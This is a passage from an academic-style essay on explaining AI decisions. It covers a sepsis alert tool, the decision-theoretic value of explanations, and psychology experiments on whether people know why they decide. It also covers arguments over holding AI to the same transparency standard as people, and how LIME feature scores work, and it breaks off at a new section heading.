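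The team made no deliberate effort to explain the scores. US regulations promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause, so knowing the cause would not have changed what the doctors did. Experts also disagree about how to define sepsis and often about whether a given patient has it, which makes it hard to say what a correct explanation of a score would contain.

The staff did want other information. With their help, the team wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet in the style of a drug label. It listed the model's inputs, the patients on whom the team had tested it, and its performance. It recommended using the model to pick out patients who needed a closer look, and warned against using it to diagnose sepsis or, without further testing, in intensive care. It also stated that the model's high scores come without a rationale.

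This was enough partly because a high score triggered only a phone call. At the threshold the team chose, only about one in five of the patients whom the model marked as high risk had sepsis, which would be a poor basis for starting treatment but can justify a call. The team had reason to worry about false alarms, since an earlier alert system had interrupted staff more than 100 times a day over certain patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications.

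The doctors still expected reasons, so nurses got into the habit of reading a patient's chart before they called. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation even though a model's output doesn't, and that getting from the output to the decision takes real work. They were reporting on their own tool, and the trial of its effect on patients was still under way. Their account is good evidence that staff can work with an unexplained score, but it doesn't show that patients were better off.

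The philosopher Alex London has argued for a general rule along these lines. According to *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026), he points out that medicine often relies on associations that researchers have tested but can't explain, and he would put accuracy first. His critics reply that trust also requires justification and accountability, and some want medical AI to offer causal hypotheses that scientists can test. Mattioli and Pelillo think the standard should vary with the task. In their view, feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a counterfactual or an account of the mechanism. London's rule suits the sepsis tool well because doctors already had an agreed treatment and made the diagnosis themselves. It is less useful to the chief medical officer, who can't yet be sure that the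 accuracy measured in Beijing will hold at her hospital.

### What an explanation is worth

Decision theory can quantify these differences. The value of a piece of information is how much it improves the best available action. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies this principle to explanations of AI models.

Suppose a model names the skin condition in a photograph, choosing from a long list, and is right in 80% of cases. A family doctor can either follow the model or refer the patient to a specialist. Following a correct prediction is worth 1 and following a wrong one is worth 0. A referral is worth 0.6, because the specialist usually gets the answer right but the patient has to wait. If the doctor can't tell good predictions from bad ones, her best policy is to follow the model every time, which is worth 0.80 on average.

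Now suppose an explanation flags the 20% of cases in which the model has relied on something irrelevant, such as the lighting, and is right only 30% of the time. These cases contribute 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the total of 0.80, so the other cases contribute 0.74. If the doctor refers the flagged patients and follows the model for the rest, she gets 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.86, so the explanation is worth 0.06 per patient.

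If specialists are so scarce that a referral is worth only 0.2, referring the flagged patients would give her 0.74 + 0.04 = 0.78. She does better by following the model, even when she knows it relied on the lighting. The explanation is as accurate as before and she understands it just as well, but it adds nothing because it doesn't change what she should do.

| Worth of a referral | Best result without the explanation | Best result with it | Worth of the explanation |
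|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The explanation also doesn't help when referrals are very good. The model is right in 0.74 ÷ 0.8 = 92.5% of the unflagged cases, so if a referral is worth more than 0.925, the doctor should refer everyone. The explanation helps only when a referral is worth between 0.3 and 0.925, and it helps most at 0.8, where without it she would be indifferent between following the model and referring.

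In general, let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the worth of taking action *a* when the truth is *s*, and let *v* be the information. Its value is

E<sub>*v*</sub>[max<sub>*a*</sub> E(*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E(*u*(*a*, *s*)),

where E stands for an average. The left-hand term is the average result for someone who sees the information and then picks the best action in each case. The right-hand term is the result of the best single action for someone who has to choose without it.

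Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who is considering a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. The doctor should then order the biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 0.5. An explanation that raises her estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 may teach her a good deal about the model, but it doesn't change her decision, whereas one that raises it from 0.45 to 0.55 does.

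They also prove that someone who already had the features of a case and the model's prediction, and could make perfect use of both, would gain nothing from an explanation. Software computes the explanation from those same features and that prediction. The family doctor has the photograph, and an ideal reasoner would know from its lighting that the model is unreliable in this case. The doctor can't work this out herself, so the flag helps her. The result doesn't cover people who lack some of the features, such as an applicant who has never seen what the bank holds on file about her.

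The value of an explanation therefore depends on what its reader can already do. Guo and colleagues recommend estimating three quantities. Before involving any users, researchers should estimate how much an ideal reasoner would gain from all the information in each case, because explanations are pointless if this gain is close to zero. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimate the gain for the biopsy decision at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the best blanket policy achieves. Researchers should then collect people's unaided decisions to find out how much of this gain people are missing. They should run an experiment last, to measure how much people gain from the explanation.

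Guo and colleagues applied this to two published experiments and found that the tasks differed greatly in how much there was to gain. People can usually tell whether a product review is favourable, so the explanations could add almost nothing to what they already knew and, unsurprisingly, hardly helped. People are much worse at spotting fake hotel reviews, so explanations could add more there.

The same method can show how much explanation is enough. Guo and colleagues trained two neural networks on online comments, one with toxic comments included and one without. The task was to tell whether a network had been trained on the toxic ones. The researchers extracted internal features with a sparse autoencoder, and each explanation listed the one to five features that mattered most for a given input. For an ideal reasoner, the value of the explanation rose up to three features and then levelled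 off. The researchers used a language model in place of human readers, and its accuracy improved by 2 percentage points with three features and by 4 with five. A language model is a rough substitute for a person, but the difference between its results and the ideal reasoner's suggests that people may need more features than an ideal reasoner does, or training in how to use the explanations they get.

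These calculations require a fact that someone can be right or wrong about, and an agreed value for each outcome. Some reasons for wanting to understand something don't easily fit these requirements. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, argue that people also want to understand things to work out their own goals, take part in public decisions or satisfy their curiosity. Such understanding can matter to someone even if it never improves a particular choice.

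### When a falsehood serves the purpose

If an explanation is good whenever it serves a purpose, a comforting falsehood could be a good explanation. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, Kim (2018) calls this a thorny problem for every pragmatic theory. He asks why we shouldn't hypnotise oncologists if the only aim is to get more of them to trust an AI system's diagnoses.

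Kim's solution is to add conditions. An explanation is good to the extent that its audience can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It must also be reasonably accurate, and the audience must not be answering correctly by luck, which an examiner can check by varying the questions. In his example, a bank's AI system refuses a black applicant a mortgage. The bank discovers that the system has linked African American names to poorer areas, and those areas to missed repayments. Its explanation is good only if the applicant can now say with confidence that a name that sounded white would have improved his chances. Hypnotised oncologists would fail a test of this kind, because they would trust the system without being able to say when its diagnosis would change.

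Kim doesn't require an explanation to be strictly true. He would let a teacher tell a small child that humans descended from apes, although both descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape. He leaves open how accurate an explanation must be, and the examiner still has to decide which questions are relevant. If a bank tested applicants' understanding only with questions about income and debt, its explanation could score high without revealing the effect of their names.

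Nyrup and Robinson accept the problem in an extreme form. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives ask why. Suppose also that the only purpose under discussion is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. If they believe in astrology, an account of the stars' influence might do this well, and it would be a good explanation by the definition.

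Nyrup and Robinson reply that this would be so only in that context. They compare "good explanation" to "big". Something 18 centimetres long is big for an insect but not for a person. People almost always want a story that is at least partly true, and astrology can't give them one, because the stars neither affect the patient nor enter into the model's calculation. If a doctor aimed only to comfort relatives with a story, Nyrup and Robinson would object on ethical grounds. Treating relatives this way is paternalistic and may be manipulative, and medical ethics requires doctors to tell patients the truth about their condition and the basis for decisions about them. They think this is a stronger criticism than saying astrology doesn't count as an explanation. They also want to allow for the view that a dying patient may sometimes need a meaningful story more than an accurate one.

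This reply keeps the ethical question in the open, but it concedes more than it needs to. The purpose can determine which conclusions matter, but not whether they are true. Zhu and colleagues write that whether someone understands enough depends on the person, the subject and the purpose, but what is true does not depend on anyone's preferences. If understanding means drawing *correct* inferences, the relatives have gained comfort from the astrological story but no understanding of the patient or the prediction. A doctor may still decide that comfort matters more, but she can't claim to have explained anything.

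The value calculation partly protects against comforting falsehoods, because it scores each decision by what actually happens. A false story that led the oncologists to trust every diagnosis would have no value, or negative value if it made them ignore real warnings. But if the system's maker counted the oncologists' trust itself as the payoff, hypnotizing them into trusting the system would score very well.

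### Who may set the purpose?

Nyrup and Robinson don't say whose purposes should count. They regard this as a dispute about values, and claim only that their definition forces people to argue about it openly.

In the skin model example, the value of the explanation depends on whose figures are used. Suppose the hospital pays for referrals and values one at 0.2, while patients, who bear the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, value one at 0.6. The explanation is worth 0.06 per case by the patients' figures but nothing by the hospital's, so the hospital has no reason to pay for the software. Both sides can agree on how the model works and on the arithmetic, and still disagree about whether the doctor needs to understand the model better.

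Guo and colleagues offer a remedy for some disagreements of this sort. One explanation is more informative than another if an ideal reasoner could do at least as well with it whatever the payoffs. For a yes-or-no question, researchers can check this with a simple family of payoffs, each defined by the probability at which the decision maker would switch from one action to the other. If one explanation does at least as well at every threshold, the hospital and the patients both have reason to prefer it, even if they disagree about what a referral is worth. Often, though, each explanation does better at some thresholds. The method also assumes that everyone is asking about the same fact. Varying the payoffs doesn't cover cases where a loan officer wants to know whether an applicant will repay and a regulator wants to know whether the model treats people born abroad unfairly.

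People with different questions can often get different explanations. A bank can give the regulator statistics on thousands of decisions and tell the applicant which change would have reversed hers. One of Zhu and colleagues' proposed designs gives each audience its own view of a shared body of evidence, though they have tried their approach only on hypothetical cases. Conflicts are harder to resolve when one party's purpose interferes with another's, as when a bank withholds details to stop applicants gaming its model. Nyrup and Robinson accept that secrecy can be legitimate.

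There are good reasons not to leave the choice to the provider alone. A bank could decide that its explanations should make refused applicants feel fairly treated, and then use a survey to show that it had succeeded. Mattioli and Pelillo object to such evaluations because they equate trust with user satisfaction.

Users' wishes are not a sufficient guide either. An applicant who doesn't know that her address might count against her won't ask about it. A regulator can insist on purposes that users don't think of, and Kim suggests that regulators could set a minimum score on his test for each field. But a regulator looking for patterns across thousands of decisions may care little whether one applicant can work out what to do next.

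Zhu and colleagues offer a more promising starting point in their discussion of accountability. They hold that people need understanding that fits their responsibilities, along with the evidence and authority to act on it. On this view, a doctor who must answer for withdrawing life support would have a claim to understand how far the prediction applies to her patient, regardless of what the model's maker intended. The same idea can be extended to people who must respond to a decision. A refused loan applicant has to choose whether to correct an error, pay off a debt, challenge the decision or try another bank, and an explanation designed only to reassure her doesn't help her choose.

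## Do people explain their own decisions any more fully?

Suppose the bank stops using its model and lets the loan officer decide. He reads the woman's application and refuses her, saying that her debts are too high for her income. Most people would accept that as an explanation. Yet the officer can't say exactly how he weighed her debts against her steady job, and he may not know whether he would have been more generous to someone who reminded him of his sister. If a partial account from him is enough, it seems unfair to demand a complete one for a model. The strength of this comparison depends on how well people know the causes of their own decisions, which psychologists have tested by experiment.

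### Explaining a choice of stockings

In the best-known experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When interviewers asked them why, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it. Position also influenced 378 people who compared four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that people had carried over a habit of shopping around before they commit themselves.

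In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered simple questions. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20% on average. Almost nobody mentioned the word pairs when asked to explain an answer, though nearly all the students could still recall them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. Some of them were probably right, since the 10% rate without the word pairs suggests that about half of those who gave the expected answer after learning a pair would have given it anyway.

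Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a decision by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to decide that way, not by looking back at how they reached it. An experiment with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* supports this. The passage describes a drunken mother who accidentally lets her baby drown. Of the 152 students in the experiment, those who read it without a description of the baby's messy crib found it just as moving as those who read it with the description. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving. Students who had not read the description predicted almost exactly the same effect, so reading it gave students no better insight into how it affected them than guessing did.

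If this is right, people's explanations will often be correct. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and a loan officer who blames high debts is citing such a cause. His explanation is least reliable when the real influence is one he would consider irrelevant, such as the applicant's accent. We can't estimate from the experiments how often that happens, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They admit they were no better than the participants at predicting what would make a difference.

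### Defending a choice that someone else made

Experiments on groups can't show that any particular shopper was wrong about herself, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the photograph and, for some pairs, asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick, with a second card hidden behind the first, to hand over the rejected face instead.

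People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 cases (13%), or at most 26% counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. They noticed no more often when the two faces looked very different. Unlimited time to choose helped a little, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people immediately spotted no more than 27% of the swaps.

Most people therefore justified a choice they hadn't made. Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some could not have been true. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say he preferred her because she had dark hair. Others fit the original choice instead, as when a person holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled.

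Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. It doesn't establish that people make up their explanations all the time, even though they sounded the same whether or not the experimenter had swapped the photographs. Someone holding the wrong photograph has been misled about what she chose, and she has good reason to trust that it is the one she pointed to. A loan officer might likewise defend a refusal he never made if a colleague handed him a file he had approved, wrongly stamped "refused", and asked him to explain the decision. This would show that he can produce a convincing explanation without remembering his reasons, but not that he would invent his explanation of a real refusal.

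### When people do know how they decided

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, repeated the experiment with faces, but for some of the choices an expert interviewer helped people describe how they had chosen. With this help, people detected the swap 80% of the time. Petitmengin and colleagues agree that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that people can become aware of it with the right mental effort. The result is encouraging, but spotting a swap shows only that someone remembers which face she preferred, and she may still be wrong about why she preferred it.

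The best evidence in favour of self-reports comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between two options, each with nine attributes. Some chose between rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and others chose between films. Afterwards they reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting statistical models to the choices, then compared these estimates with the reported weights.

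The reported weights closely matched the estimated ones. On a scale where 1 means the two rose and fell exactly in line and 0 means they had no relationship, the average was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, so they only had to name it to score well. Among people who relied on more than one attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

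Morris and colleagues also checked whether people had worked out their weights by noticing what they kept choosing. They showed other participants all of a person's choices and paid them to estimate that person's weights. These observers were less accurate than the choosers, which suggests that the choosers had some direct knowledge of how they had decided. The choosers also did better than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

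They were less accurate about *how* they had combined the attributes. Only about 40% weighed all of them together, as many earlier studies had assumed everyone did. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute. Reports of these shortcuts were better than chance, but they matched the estimates much less closely than the reports of weights did. A loan officer might likewise know that debt mattered most to him without knowing whether he had weighed everything else or looked only at debt.

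These results can be reconciled with the stockings study. Morris and colleagues asked people only about nine listed attributes, not about whether a home had an advantage because it appeared on the right. Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that hardly anyone would regard as a reason. People may well be good at reporting the considerations they deliberately compare but bad at detecting everything else that affects them. A person's explanation of a decision would then be more reassuring to an applicant who wants to know whether her debts mattered than to one who suspects that her accent did.

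*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics have confused a mental process with its causes. On this view, a shopper could be right that she compared the stockings and judged the last pair the finest. Its position would have influenced her comparison, but introspection was never supposed to reveal such influences. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what influenced a decision. If an applicant's accent made the officer read her file less generously, she has the same grievance whether her accent was part of his reasoning or a cause of it.

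### Unknown causes and borrowed reasons

People may be unaware of something that influenced their decision. They may also give a reason that would justify the decision but did not produce it. Both seem to have happened with the stocking shoppers, but either can happen without the other.

Nisbett and Wilson borrow a simple example of unawareness from the psychologist George Miller. A woman who is asked for her mother's maiden name answers at once, but when asked how she came up with it, she can only say that it just came to her. She lacks access to the cause and doesn't pretend otherwise. A loan officer who said "I had a bad feeling about this application, and I don't know why" would be equally honest, but no bank should accept that explanation.

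People can also know why they made a decision and give a different reason. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, describe judges who settle on the outcome they think is fair and then look for earlier cases to support it. The reasons they publish may be excellent, and can be useful even though they aren't what led them to the decision. The losing side can check whether the judge has described the earlier cases correctly, and a higher court may be able to overturn the ruling if not.

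The philosophers Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that showing why a decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and people's ability to contest decisions than showing how the algorithm works. Their argument is persuasive when the applicant wants to know whether the bank had good grounds to refuse her. If her debts were too high under a sensible policy, she may have little to complain about.

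But an applicant who suspects discrimination also needs to know whether the reason she was given actually decided the outcome. The officer might cite her debts when refusing her, then cite a steady job when approving a man with the same finances, much as a language model did with the paired loan applications of Arcuschin and colleagues. Asking the officer to be honest may not help, since he probably believes what he says.

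### The double-standard argument

Zerilli and colleagues use evidence about human decisions to argue that critics hold AI systems to an unreasonably high standard. They support a right to an explanation. Their target is the idea that an ideal explanation would reveal the system's "innards", and they criticise the House of Lords committee for wanting a degree of technical transparency in law, medicine and finance that no judge, doctor or banker could provide. Their argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

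1. People cannot observe much of what produces their decisions, and they are often mistaken about it.
2. We accept the reasons they give anyway, even when the decision is important.
3. AI systems can provide explanations of the same sort.
4. The amount of explanation a decision requires depends on what is at stake, and it makes no difference whether a person or a machine decides.
5. It is therefore wrong to require AI systems to explain their decisions more fully than people do.

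The third premise relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes three ways to explain and predict what something does. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and chemistry. From the design stance, we use knowledge of how the parts are meant to work together. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as an agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and goals. Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving to buy a house. This explains her evening well, and much better than a list of the state of every neuron in her brain would. They think the reasons officials give for their decisions explain those decisions in the same way, whatever is happening in the officials' brains.

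They want explanations that tell people which considerations counted and how much, as a judge might describe the factors behind a sentence, but they do not claim that a model literally has beliefs and desires. One of their examples is a model that sets car insurance prices. The explanation given to a driver could be a feature attribution, which lists how strongly her age, experience and night-time trips affected the result, or a counterfactual explanation, such as a statement that she would have qualified for the cheapest price if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

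One objection to Zerilli and colleagues' fourth premise is that a single algorithm may decide the fate of millions of people. They answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that we should expect more explanation whenever so much is at stake. Another objection is that nobody can fine, dismiss or disgrace an algorithm. They reply that such penalties exist because people are tempted to behave badly and software is not. This reply is less convincing, since companies that sell or use the software may be tempted to hide its faults.

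The second premise also needs more support. People may accept an explanation because it is good or merely because someone has offered one. Zerilli and colleagues themselves mention an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she said "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing. If we accept the reasons of judges and loan officers too easily, consistency might require us to demand more of them. The argument works only if the standard we now apply to people is about right.

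### Why people seem easier to understand

Algorithms worry people more than human decision-makers do, even though human decisions are also obscure. *The Human Black-Box*, a 2022 set of experiments by Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, traced part of this difference to an illusion of understanding. The researchers asked some people how well they understood how a judge assesses the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and asked others the same question about an algorithm. Half of the participants rated their understanding straight away, while the other half first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to make people realise how little they know. The researchers repeated the experiment, asking about recruiters who assess video interviews and radiologists who read scans, with about 400 participants each time.

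The table gives average ratings from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand").

| Decision maker | Rating given straight away | Rating given after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

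At first, people were much more confident that they understood how the human decides than how the algorithm does, but most of that difference disappeared when they had to explain what the human does. For the judge, it fell from 1.39 points to 0.19. For recruiters, a difference of 0.80 remained, so people may know a little more about how recruiters work, or the illusion of understanding may persist even after they try to explain.

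Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that the judge does much the same. In one experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess a defendant's risk and told others that it is very difficult. They measured how much participants overestimated their understanding of the judge by how far their ratings fell after they tried to explain. The ratings fell by 1.38 points among those who thought the task was easy and 0.48 among those who thought it was hard. What participants were told had no reliable effect on how they rated the algorithm. In another experiment, participants who first described how they differed from a radiologist lost most of their misplaced confidence about radiologists.

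The experiments measured how well people *felt* they understood and did not test whether they could predict what a judge would decide. They still undermine one defence of the double standard, that we can see how a human decision-maker thinks. A defendant who believes she understands the judge may only be imagining what she would do in the judge's place.

The Psychologist quotes the researchers' conclusion that stricter transparency rules for inscrutable but more accurate algorithms may be impractical and perhaps harmful. That doesn't follow from the illusion alone, because people who discover that they understand neither the judge nor the algorithm could reasonably ask for better explanations of both.

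### Reasons to ask more of algorithms

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that some situations, such as malfunctions, call for a higher standard. They discuss the Lion Air crash, in which 189 people died after a faulty sensor misreported the angle of a Boeing 737 Max and an automatic system responded by pushing the nose down. From the intentional stance, one could say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it. That description is accurate but omits what investigators most need to know, which is that the design allowed one bad sensor to bring down the plane.

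We sometimes explain human conduct this way too. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention people who shout obscenities because of a neurological disorder. We explain their behaviour by the disorder, not by a wish to insult anyone. But scientists still can't trace most human decisions to the workings of the brain, while engineers can examine an algorithm's design and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this gives engineers a greater responsibility to make the algorithm transparent, provided the cost is reasonable.

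Their other situation is a model whose internal features mean nothing to us. They imagine a neural network that looks for dogs in pictures. Its inputs are 1,200 values, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>1200</sub>, each giving the colour of one pixel, and one of the features that decides the result is

*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>7</sup> · (1/*x*<sub>2</sub><sup>3</sup>) · *x*<sub>4</sub> · ∛*x*<sub>5</sub>.

No ordinary belief corresponds to this formula. Perhaps the network would have detected a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but knowing that would not tell anyone what the network will do with the next picture. Dennett allows us to treat something as having beliefs only if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that the intentional stance fails here, which leaves only explanations of the design.

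This is a serious problem for the third premise, but it affects some models more than others. The applicant understands the inputs to the bank's model, such as debts and income, so she can use an explanation in those terms however strangely the model combines them. If nothing in a model has an ordinary meaning, a description of its design may help an engineer or an accident investigator, but it probably won't help her. The argument therefore supports a higher standard for such experts more clearly than for everyone a model affects.

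Even if people and algorithms are equally hard to see into, algorithms are much easier to test. In that respect they clearly have more potential for transparency than people, although Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had claimed that algorithms have more. A bank can rerun its model with only the address changed, but it can't ask a loan officer to forget an application and consider it afresh. Nisbett and Wilson needed dozens of shoppers to discover the effect of position, and they still couldn't say which of them it had influenced.

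In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that opaque AI may be as transparent as people, but argues that the important question is what the hidden processes might lead to. Those behind human decisions evolved slowly and vary little between people, so we have a fair idea of what they will and won't lead to. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. As an extreme case, Hill cites writers who fear that an AI system might turn the universe into paper clips, which no human official would decide to do. The more ordinary worry is that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it, whereas people tend to discriminate in familiar ways.

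Hill is right that equal transparency does not mean equal risk. We let an experienced surgeon work with little supervision because surgeons have a long record, and a newcomer with strange habits would need more watching even if both explained themselves equally well. But Hill probably overstates how predictable people are. Nisbett and Wilson chose influences they expected to matter and found that most of them didn't, while others they had dismissed did. Unfamiliar risks also may not call for fuller explanations. If a model may discriminate in ways nobody has thought of, the bank needs to test it widely and keep checking its results, and an individual applicant would gain little from a longer explanation of why she was refused.

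### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters (2022) points out in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people commit themselves when they give reasons, and explanation software does not. Someone who says "I rejected this applicant because she lacks experience" will be accused of inconsistency by his colleagues if he hires an equally inexperienced person the next day, so he will try to act on the reason he gave. Even if that reason did not cause the original decision, it can cause later ones, an effect philosophers call mindshaping.

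Later research on choice blindness provides some evidence for this. People who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. In another experiment, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a question about policy. Many accepted the reversed answer as their own, and some still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

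An explanation produced by separate software has no such effect. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation method that attributes the prediction to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The method will keep making this mistake until someone notices and corrects it, whereas a judge who falsely cited age might start to pay attention to it. Peters adds that even a professional's unexplained hunches may come from training in which other people criticised and corrected her reasoning. Peters also mentions a related argument by Jocelyn Maclure that courts and other institutions make up for the limits of individual decision-makers.

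Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, which seems right, though it is hard to say how often. Peters argues that people must usually act on the reasons they give, because they are rarely accused of inconsistency. But a refused applicant doesn't see the officer's other files, so she can't complain that he treated similar cases differently. Nor does it help her if the officer follows his stated reason in later decisions. He may have refused her because of her accent, said it was her debts, and only then become stricter about debt. The experiments even suggest that someone can become attached to a reason that was false from the start.

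A bank can also imitate part of this mechanism. If it tells an applicant that the model would have approved her with debts of £4,000, it can promise to approve her if she reduces them to £4,000 and nothing else changes. The commitment comes from the bank rather than the model, and she can hold the bank to it.

### Consideration owed to the applicant

Another argument for asking more of AI is that someone facing a serious decision may be owed due consideration, meaning that the decider pays attention to the facts that matter in her case and ignores those that don't. A loan officer can give her this even though he can't trace every influence on his judgement. He may notice, for example, that all her late payments date from a month she spent in hospital. If a model scores her application and nobody reads it, nobody has considered her case in this sense, however accurate the score. The bank would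 have to show in some other way that it had taken her circumstances into account.

The argument doesn't favour human deciders in general. An officer who dislikes an applicant on sight and refuses her without opening the file hasn't considered her either, and citing debt ratios afterwards only hides that. The argument also doesn't require a complete explanation. A full record of the model's calculation would not show the applicant that anyone had thought about her month in hospital. It would help her more to know which facts counted and to be able to tell a person about those the application form left out.

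### What equal treatment would require

If all these replies failed, and people and AI systems should meet exactly the same standard, then nobody would be entitled to demand a complete account of how a decision came about, because no judge, doctor or loan officer could give one. That would rule out the strictest reading of the House of Lords committee's "full and satisfactory explanation" and support the pragmatists' view that an explanation can leave out most of the process.

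A plausible explanation is not always good enough, even if people explain their own decisions no more fully than models do. Johansson and colleagues found that people gave confident, detailed and false reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen. When a decision matters, we don't usually rely on the decider's word alone. Lawyers question witnesses, and an employer accused of discrimination may have to show how it treated other candidates. These checks exist because people know that a good reason may not be the real one. They are imperfect, and Zerilli and colleagues stress how narrow the grounds of appeal against a judge can be.

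In later work, Zerilli explicitly states a similar condition. An explanation in terms of reasons is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, but it has to match how the system behaves, and deeper explanations are sometimes necessary. According to Peters, Zerilli wants such explanations to predict a system's outputs at least as accurately as people's explanations predict their own decisions. Peters knew of no study comparing the two, so it is unclear how high this standard is.

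The bank can at least check each explanation it gives against its model. The loan officer could never check his own reasons this way, but that doesn't excuse the bank from doing so.

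## What can a user infer from feature scores and counterfactuals?

An applicant refused a loan usually sees only a summary of how the bank's model behaves, such as a list of feature scores or one suggested change, and has to work out what follows from it. If debt has the highest score, would paying off debt get her the loan? If debts of £4,000 would have been low enough, would £3,000 be low enough too? The answers depend on how the software calculates the explanation, and often on facts about the model that the explanation leaves out.

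### A simple model fitted near one application

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the local surrogate method that Fleisher defends. For the refused applicant, LIME would make several thousand copies of her application with some entries changed and run the bank's model on each. It would then fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. The weights in that sum are the feature scores she sees.

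In symbols, let *x* be her application, *z* a changed copy and *f*(*z*) the bank's score for that copy. The copy's importance is

π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²),

where *D* is the distance between the two applications and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ<sub>*z*</sub> π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*).

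The sum measures how badly *g* fits, and Ω(*g*) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues limited complexity by capping the number of features. The simple model can also use plainer inputs than the original, such as a list of the words present when the original is a text classifier.

The choice of σ can decide what the applicant concludes. Suppose the bank's model gives her 0.794 for any debt above £4,000 and 0.65 for any debt at or below it. She owes £9,000. If σ is £2,000, a copy with debts of £4,000 has an importance of exp(−6.25), or about 0.002, so almost all the copies that influence the fitted line score 0.794. The line is nearly flat, and debt gets a score close to zero. If σ is £5,000, the same copy has an importance of 0.37, and debt gets a clearly positive score. Both results describe the model correctly, but over different ranges. An applicant who saw only the first would wrongly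 conclude that paying off debt was pointless. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) also reports that local models can give widely varying estimates of a feature's importance, even when the original model has only one input.

LIME has been more convincing as a way to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier correctly sorted 94% of messages outside its training data, but for one message LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The researchers then found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer can use a LIME score as a reason to look further without relying on its exact size.

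Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that even the best weighted sum may fit poorly if the model behaves irregularly close to the input. They suggested measuring the fit and showing the result to the user.

### Sharing out the difference from the average

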